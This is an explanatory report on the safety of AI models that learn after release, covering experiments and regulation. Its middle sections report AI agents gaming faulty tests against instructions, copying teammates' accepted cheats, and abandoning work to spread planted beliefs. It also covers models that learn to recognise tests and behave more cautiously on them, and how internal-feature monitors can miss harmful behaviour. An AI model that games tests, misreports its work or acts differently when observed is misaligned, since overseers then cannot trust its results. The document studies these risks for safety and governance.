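**Uncontrolled generalisation.** Before release, developers can remove training tasks that reward cheating and add ones that encourage good conduct. After release, what the model practises depends on the work it is given. An agent that negotiates prices all day would learn whatever closes deals, and its developer couldn't easily control how that lesson carried over to other work. Similarly, a person who bills clients by the hour may gradually become less honest about how they spend their time. This route has the best experimental support, because emergent misalignment and the goblins both show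 that the effects of narrow training can spread in unexpected directions.

**Reflection.** An agent with a lasting memory could also reconsider its goals and retain the changes. It might notice that several of its rules serve a common purpose and replace them with that purpose. Suppose a sales agent has separate rules about being honest, answering quickly and not pressing customers to buy. It might decide that all three are ways to keep customers happy, and then lie whenever a lie would please them more. People reason like this when they replace everyday morality with a single principle such as utilitarianism, with results that range from admirable to terrible.

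Researchers disagree about whether agents would question their main goals. Planning often involves asking whether an intermediate step is worthwhile, but an agent can do that without questioning the whole task. For now, the case that values could change this way rests on argument and an analogy with people.

One copy of a model could pass a goal to others through messages, shared notes or shared weight updates. Goals that involve gaining long-term influence might spread especially well, because a copy with such a goal has a reason to pass it on. Agents already work in teams and share files, so researchers have been able to test parts of this idea.

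### Cheating and other ideas that spread

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each working session as a separate agent. Most sessions used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. Vaid told the agents to report any task they couldn't complete and forbade them to write code designed only to pass the test.

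In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Rejecting the cheat only partly protected against this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheats in the record also cheated.

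Agents may have taken an accepted cheat as permission, and they often cited it that way in their written reasoning. The record also gave them working code for an otherwise impossible test, which helps explain why some copied even a rejected cheat. Warnings worked better, at least before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one teammate's unlabelled cheat. With one warning from an honest teammate, 12 cheated, and with two warnings, 2 did.

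Vaid also placed a single persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

None of these experiments changed a model's weights, so they don't show that cheating altered an agent's lasting values. The evidence on persistence is mixed. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Vaid leaves open what would happen if an accepted cheat entered a shared memory or a training set.

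Agents can also pass beliefs to one another and store them in memory files. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team of six a belief and an instruction to spread it. Other agents adopted the belief, wrote it into their memory files and sometimes abandoned their programming work to promote it. In one run, a team began promoting whale conservation. Harmful beliefs spread less easily than harmless ones, and a short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all the spread. The researchers had selected the original messages over many generations for their ability to spread, so the experiments show that beliefs can spread this way but not how often they do so on their own.

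There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board, but the agents that found the board had probably started to misbehave before they found it.

### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, sets out the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which holds that a system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications. This would happen even if developers keep selecting for good behaviour, as long as they rely on the same imperfect tests. The reasoning is that alignment depends on a specific arrangement, which random changes tend to disrupt. Developers remove the faults their tests detect, while the faults their tests miss build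 up.

Frequent updates would give this process more chances to occur. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of introducing a lasting fault, and tests catch nine faults in ten. After five updates, the chance that at least one fault has escaped detection is 0.5%. After a year of updates every five hours (1,752 updates), it is 83%. This comparison somewhat overstates the risk of rapid updating, since a small update probably carries less risk than a large one.

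Clymer and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own hypothesis. A model that is misaligned but passes every test is also a very specific arrangement, so it isn't obvious why random changes would produce one. The hypothesis holds only if there are far more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned, and if a model can move gradually from aligned to secretly misaligned without its performance ever suffering. Clymer and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested either claim.

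Selection might also slow the drift. In a simulation of 10,000 agents, Clymer and colleagues replaced each detectably misaligned agent with a new one based on the current population. The agents most prone to drift disappeared early, so alignment fell in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, about as much between steps 10 and 20 as between steps 20 and 40. But if agents that drifted slowly were rare at the start, hidden misalignment had more time to build up.

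Clymer and colleagues ran only one experiment with real models, and it was small. They trained Llama 3 70B on ordinary instructions, then gave it dilemmas in which it could protect itself by breaking the law or misleading people. Its behaviour barely changed. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned during similar training and then less so, which doesn't fit a steady drift. They call the results inconclusive, and expect the drift hypothesis to prove either false or unimportant in practice. They note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which wasn't trained to be honest or harmless, still produced mostly benign reasoning. They think drift could matter more for future systems that have longer memories and are better at hiding their aims.

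### Can developers keep a learning model safe?

A company whose model learns from live use could repeat some safety training on each checkpoint before releasing it, but existing results suggest that this would help only partly. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into the Alpaca fine-tuning data, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies with the worst safety grade fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, and the model remained less safe than before fine-tuning. Shao and colleagues gave an Absolute Zero model some safety training after it had trained itself, and its rate of safe replies rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Both studies used lighter safety training than a developer's original, so more thorough training might do better.

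Developers could also limit how far updates move a model. In the earlier example, a stronger penalty (β = 2) would let one round of training on approval raise compliance with the harmful request from 10% to only 15%. But if developers measure the distance from the latest checkpoint in each round, the changes add up, and compliance reaches 94% after ten rounds. It stays at 15% if they always measure from the original model. Developers therefore need to measure from a fixed version that somebody has tested.

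*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that limiting changes to a model's weights doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will change only slightly. Each layer of the network responds to signals from earlier layers, and if those signals shift enough, nearly unchanged weights can still produce a harmful answer.

Written notes are easier to check and delete than weight updates. But Zhao and colleagues found that notes could weaken safeguards even when each one was harmless, so checking them one at a time could miss the problem. Shao and colleagues partly restored their coding agent's safeguards by telling it to treat its notes only as references. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Readable notes are also easy to copy, so bad ideas can spread more easily.

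The most optimistic reply is that live learning could correct faults sooner. If a model behaves badly in a situation no tester foresaw, its developer could add that situation to the next round of training and release a correction within hours. With the goblins, GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI discovered the source of the habit, so the company had to suppress it with an added instruction. A faster training cycle might have removed the habit from the weights sooner, but only after somebody had noticed it and found the reward behind it. That took OpenAI months, even though the evidence was visible in users' conversations.

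## How can a system that keeps changing be tested and regulated?

Finding faults usually depends on testing, but test results apply only to the checkpoint tested, and a model that keeps learning soon differs from it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wants regulators to require reports that state how long their results will remain valid, but accepts that there is no mature theory for working this out.

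Some tests take much longer than a fast update cycle. Experts might spend four weeks studying whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer releases a new version every five hours, it will have released about 134 more by the time they finish. Automated tests like Cursor's are short enough to run between training and release, but a four-week study is not.

Separate models for each customer make the problem worse. Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model, updated every minute. That would be 263 million versions a year, and Chan points out that current evaluations are already too expensive to run continually on one model.

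### The arithmetic of repeated release

A five-hour cycle produces about 1,752 updates a year. If each has a probability p of carrying a serious fault that the tests miss, and the updates are independent of one another, the chance of at least one such fault in n updates is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of a missed fault per update | Chance in a year of monthly updates | Chance in a year of five-hour updates |
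|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 83% |
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 16% |
| 0.001% | 0.012% | 1.7% |

A developer who wants to keep the yearly risk below 2% therefore needs a process that lets through no more than about one serious fault in 100,000 updates. That would be very hard to demonstrate. Even to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 releases in a row without a serious fault, which would take more than 20 months.

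The assumption of independence leaves out several things, including that the same tests have the same gaps every time. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a company's tests have a gap that lets a fault into every release of the year, and that otherwise no fault gets through. Each release still has a 0.1% chance of being faulty, but the chance of any faulty release that year is 0.1%, compared with 83% under independence. The average number of faulty releases per year is 1.75 in both cases, but shared gaps concentrate them in rare years when many releases are faulty.

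Faults also carry over from one update to the next, because each checkpoint starts from the previous one's weights. How long a fault lasts therefore matters as much as how often one appears. At 1.75 faults a year, users would have a faulty model for less than two days a year if the company found and removed each fault within a day, but for about 53 days if that took a month.

The calculation also assumes that a fault arrives in a single update, but it may build up over hundreds of them. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful test requests, and each update lowers that figure by 0.01 percentage points. With 1,000 test requests, chance typically moves the measured rate by about 0.4 points, so a comparison with the previous release would not reveal such a small drop. After a year, the true rate would be about 80%. A comparison with the original version would start to show the decline within about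 a month.

### Automatic checks and staged releases

Automatic checks before every release are the most practical safeguard, and Cursor already used them in its live loop. They work best against faults that somebody has anticipated. OpenAI's checks before the April 2025 update of GPT-4o included no test for sycophancy, so running them more often would not have helped.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a company checks 50 measures and a sound release has a 1% chance of failing each one, about 39% of sound releases will fail at least one. With a release every five hours, that comes to nearly two false alarms a day. The company can reduce these by repeating any failed check with new questions. If it blocks a release only after the same check fails twice, false alarms fall to about nine a year. Engineers might instead tolerate larger drops, but that would let more real faults through.

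Chan warns that a model may adapt to repeated tests, especially if it is also trained on the results. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that a model could learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of testing and respond more cautiously to them. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping test conversations out of the training data and regularly replacing the questions, but new questions make it harder to compare scores over time.

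Metamorphic testing is suited to situations where the right answers change. Testers check that the system behaves the same when something irrelevant changes. For example, Chan says a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. Chan notes that this technique has not yet been applied to models that learn continually, and doubts that it would be enough.

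After the automatic checks, a company can give a new checkpoint to a small share of its users first. Suppose a product handles a million requests every five hours, and a five-hour trial sends 1% of them to the new version. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 would appear about once during the trial, with a 37% chance of not appearing at all. After the full release, it would occur about 100 times every five hours. Staged release is therefore good at catching common faults that users notice at once, but the trial would have to last a week to catch a mistake that takes a week to discover.

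A company could still learn quickly by running the five-hour loop with volunteers and giving everyone else one thoroughly tested version a month. But the volunteers might not be typical, and customers who wanted a fast correction would have to wait.

### Logs and restarts

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests that regulators require detailed logs of what a model learned after release. Combined with saved checkpoints, logs can make the source of a fault easier to find, though they don't prevent faults. If a fault appeared during a year and then persisted, investigators could test the middle checkpoint, see which half of the year contains the change, and repeat with that half. They would need at most 11 tests to find the first faulty version among 1,752. This works only if they have a test that reliably detects the fault.

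Knowing which update introduced a fault doesn't show which user's data caused it. A single cycle of Composer's live loop drew on billions of tokens. Keeping all those tokens for years would also conflict with users' interest in having their data deleted.

*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of the course Fundamentals of Secure AI Systems with Personal Data, describes a compromise that many organisations use, making small updates when something urgent changes and rebuilding the model from scratch every month or year. Rebuilding removes biases that have accumulated in the weights, but not biases in the data. The largest models are too expensive to rebuild often.

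### Limits on what an update can change

A more direct approach is to restrict the updates. One proposal from the Initiative, a drift bound, would require a model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that testers examined. A model that moved too far would need a new evaluation.

The result depends heavily on how the developer measures distance. Nearly unchanged weights can still produce harmful answers, so comparing answers makes more sense than comparing weights. But an average over many answers can hide a dangerous exception. Suppose a model used to refuse a certain request 99% of the time and now complies with it 99% of the time. The KL divergence for that request is 4.5, which is very large. If the other 9,999 requests in the comparison are unaffected, the average is only 0.00045. A bound tight enough to catch this would also prevent almost all learning. Developers would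 need a separate, stricter bound for dangerous requests, and would have to know in advance which requests those are.

The Initiative also proposes separating the parts of a system that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that learn. An adapter is the simplest version, but it doesn't protect the safety behaviour while the adapter is in use. Separating the parts inside one network is harder. Chan cites evidence that a skill can't easily be isolated from the broader abilities that support it.

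A filter outside the model is easier to keep separate from the model's learning. If the filter's weights never change, it will keep blocking the same outputs. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect filters to remain useful for clearly harmful text, but note that filters may miss a capability or habit the model develops later. A filter trained on past failures may also block things the model has since learned to do properly.

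Developers could monitor the internal features that produce a model's behaviour instead of testing the behaviour itself. The Initiative gives the example of a model in which 50 features are responsible for refusals. Checking them after every update would be much quicker than trying thousands of harmful requests, and it might reveal damage before the model's answers changed. Chan reports that classifiers reading a model's internal activity can match classifiers built from language models at a fraction of the cost.

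However, these methods were designed for fixed models. An update may move a feature so that the monitor measures the wrong thing, or it may leave all 50 features intact but let the model produce harmful answers in a way that doesn't involve them. Developers would have to recheck the monitor against the model's behaviour, which would reduce the effort saved. The Initiative calls this a research gap, which is fair. At present, monitoring internal features can supplement tests but not replace them.

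### Testing where a model might go

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that testers should study how a system's capabilities and tendencies change over the whole course of its learning, and they propose two tools for doing so.

The first tool is a sandbox in which many copies of the system learn from long sequences of simulated use. Testers could write the sequences, have simulated users react to the system, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals, they would pause the learning and run ordinary tests, as Kongsilp did with simulated shopping models. The results would show how ordinary use tends to change the system and how much effort an attacker would need to make it dangerous.

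The other is a monitor that predicts how a system will change. The sandbox produces many examples of a system's state, what it encountered next and how it then behaved. Engineers can train the monitor on these examples to forecast, say, whether another month of a certain kind of work would weaken a deployed system's refusals. The monitor should also report how uncertain its forecasts are. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that does something similar within a single conversation, but they have not built a monitor for systems whose weights change.

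The sandbox looks practical, at least for a few trajectories. Composer's training steps took 5 to 15 minutes in simulation, so a year's 1,752 updates would take between 6 and 18 days, plus testing time. The results are much less certain to apply to the real product.

One obstacle is chaos, the extreme sensitivity to small differences that limits weather forecasts. Suppose a difference between two copies of a model starts at one millionth of the size that would matter and doubles every ten updates. It would become large enough to matter after about 200 updates, or about six weeks if the model updates every five hours. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely would extend a reliable forecast by only about three weeks.

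A system may also have several attractors, patterns of behaviour it settles into and seldom leaves. Kongsilp's shopping models suggest what this could look like. They started from the same weights, but some learned well and others collapsed permanently. A sandbox can easily miss a rare outcome. If one history in 1,000 leads to a harmful pattern, there is a 74% chance that 300 simulated histories will include none. At the same rate, about 1,000 in a million personal models would develop one.

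Both obstacles make it easier to prove that a system has a problem than to prove that it doesn't. Two trajectories that rapidly diverge can demonstrate chaos, and one trajectory that settles into harmful behaviour proves that a harmful pattern exists. But no number of harmless runs can rule out either problem for every possible history.

Pacchiardi and colleagues want developers to design systems that avoid these problems. A contractive update rule, for example, makes two copies of a system more alike whenever they have the same experience, so early differences fade. This makes the system more predictable, but it may also lose what it learned earlier. Developers could also stop a model from learning beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable, or add a circuit-breaker that pauses learning when a monitor's confidence drops.

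The researchers concede that it may be impossible to design a general-purpose learning system without chaos or multiple attractors, and that only experiments can show whether it is. Their paper is a proposal and reports none. There is still a strong case for starting with today's memory features, because systems with these features already change in use and take fewer resources to study than models with changing weights.

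### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in having rules specifically for systems that keep learning. They apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A coding assistant does not become high-risk just because it learns.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and updates its weights every five hours using recruiters' decisions. Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) would require the company to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the input for later operations. Applicants with low rankings would rarely get interviews, so the software would seldom receive evidence that it had underrated them. The company could address this by asking recruiters to interview a few applicants chosen at random. Article 15(5) also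 requires appropriate measures against data poisoning.

Before selling the software, the company must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the software meets the Act's requirements. It needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), explains that a change is substantial under Article 3(23) if the company did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

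Taken alone, this could mean up to 1,752 new assessments a year. But paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

It isn't obvious how a company can determine in advance what its software will learn from next month's users. It can specify the training method, the schedule and the limits, but not the weights that will result. CERRE reads the exception as covering online learning that stays within the limits of the original risk assessment. On that reading, the company might promise that accuracy on a fixed set of applications will stay above 90%, that shortlisting rates for men and women will differ by no more than two percentage points, and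 that learning will stop if either limit is broken. The five-hour cycle could then continue without a new assessment, but the company would probably need one if it began using the software to choose employees for promotion.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the company has good reason to set generous limits. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, Article 43 also lets providers carry out the assessment without an outside body. The company would therefore both set the limits and judge whether the software was likely to stay within them, although regulators could still investigate.

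A planned change to one system can also disrupt others that depend on it. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and two others use that score to advise on anaesthetics and to set alarms on the ward. A planned update makes the scores more accurate. But the other systems were validated on the old scores, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed them. If the first system changed every five hours, the makers of the others would have to test them with scores that kept changing.

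The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE points out that companies often stage releases by trying updated models on a random selection of users. If regulators treated every such trial as a release, the burden would be heavy, but if they exempted all of them, companies could avoid the rules by calling their products tests. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

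None of these requirements applies to the hiring software yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed the main high-risk rules, including Article 15, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems put on the market before the relevant date will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The amendment doesn't specify when a long series of small weight updates becomes a significant change of design. A company that released its software in November 2027 could therefore argue that the design was unchanged even after updates had altered every weight.

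### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Under the Commission's guidelines, further training by the original developer never creates a new model, but is part of the same model's life cycle, even after release, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary. A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and its duties then cover only the modification.

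A model that its own developer updated every five hours would therefore still be one model after 1,752 updates. This avoids pointless paperwork, and the developer's duties continue throughout the model's life cycle. The threshold for other companies, a third of the original computing power, is harder to defend. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports cases in which fine-tuning on modest amounts of data, with far less computing power than that, quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities. Qi and colleagues likewise needed only ten examples to undo much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training.

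The Act places extra obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it treats as posing systemic risk. Developers can meet these obligations by following a voluntary code, whose safety chapter is the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Companies that sign it accept that they should keep assessing whether their safeguards work. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, another law firm's summary, describes lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points and a full risk assessment before each update of the Model Report, in which a developer explains to regulators why a model's risks are acceptable.

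The code requires a new Model Report when there are reasonable grounds to think that this explanation no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed what the model can do. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. The developer must also normally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

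An ordinary five-hour update would not trigger a new report, but a large gain in hacking ability would. Such a gain is harder to deal with when it builds up over hundreds of updates, none of them material on its own. The six-month deadline limits how long the gain could go unreported, but the developer could have released 876 versions by then. A company running such a loop would do better to base its triggers on the total change since the last full assessment.

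### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also covers changed models. It applies to frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. When a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, it must publish a transparency report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a modification is large enough to require a new report.

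Whether an update in a five-hour loop requires a new report therefore depends largely on how the developer defines a substantial change. The developer could reasonably decide that no single update is substantial. The law would be more useful if frameworks also counted accumulated change and required a new report once a model differed by a set amount from the last version reported.

The threshold of 10²⁶ calculations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model could cross it while in use. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ calculations, and each live update adds 10²¹. The model would become a frontier model after 1,000 updates, or about seven months. Wilf-Townsend argues that learning in use makes such thresholds less reliable, because a model may gain dangerous abilities from its users that no one would have predicted from its original training. This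 objection is strongest for small models that learn specialised skills with very little computing power.

### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving changes in advance. A manufacturer normally needs the agency's permission before making a significant change to a medical device. Since December 2022, US law has explicitly allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

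The agency's guidance divides a plan into three parts. The manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The guidance allows updates that install automatically and updates that differ from one hospital to another. But the agency expects a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, so a plan to let the device learn whatever users teach it would not qualify.

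Caption Guidance, an early example, uses AI to help medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before the 2022 law, and the manufacturer used a predetermined change control plan to cover future modifications. The device has a narrow purpose, and the images staff take with it can be compared with those that specialists take.

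In principle, a manufacturer could include a five-hour update cycle in such a plan and release only the updates that pass the agreed tests. But that would mean 1,752 versions a year, and testing that many on the same images would soon make the results unreliable, as described above. Replacing the images would require experts to label new ones. Monthly updates would be far easier to justify.

A general assistant would fit this approach much less well, because it has thousands of uses and nobody could list the acceptable changes to all of them. Other regulators could still adopt the FDA's principle that someone other than the developer should examine the plan before the learning starts. The EU's exception for learning systems doesn't guarantee such a review for hiring software.

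### Who is responsible for what a model learns?

Even good rules don't settle who should pay when a learning model causes harm. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a developer that takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent uses it for some time, and the agent's ordinary work unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally against clients.

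Each of them could arguably be held liable. The agent's use caused the change, but the agent didn't intend it and may have been unable to detect it. The software company chose to adapt a general model to an industry with known risks of discrimination. The developer understands the technology best, but its model was sound when released.

The company that develops a fixed model knows the most about it and controls most of what it does, which makes AI developers a natural target for regulation. Wilf-Townsend argues that learning in use could shift control to people with much less expertise. This would also weaken rules on developers' conduct, because important changes could happen after the developers had finished their work.

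The AI Act offers a partial answer. CERRE explains that whoever makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. That rule could fit the software company, which retrained the model on purpose, but it fits the insurance agent badly, since the agent only used the product as its makers intended. CERRE raises a similar difficulty with AI agents that start doing high-risk work on their own, without anyone having decided to use them for it.

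Investigators could at least use saved checkpoints to establish what happened. Suppose they give the same insurance applications to three versions of the model and find that the gap between two racial groups' approval rates is 1 percentage point in the developer's version, 2 points in the software company's and 11 in the agent's. In that case, most of the harm arose during use. The software company may still deserve much of the blame if it sold a product that could learn from the agent's decisions without any limit or warning.

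It seems most sensible to assign responsibility first to whoever designed the learning process and could stop it. In a product like Composer, that is the company, because it chooses the reward, holds the weights and decides which checkpoints to release. Responsibility is harder to assign when customers train their own copies on their own computers. Wilf-Townsend thinks a user who deliberately modifies a model to do something illegal should bear some liability, but such users may be hard to find or unable to pay. Regulators might then monitor individual copies, which would threaten users' privacy, or control how developers allow their models to change.
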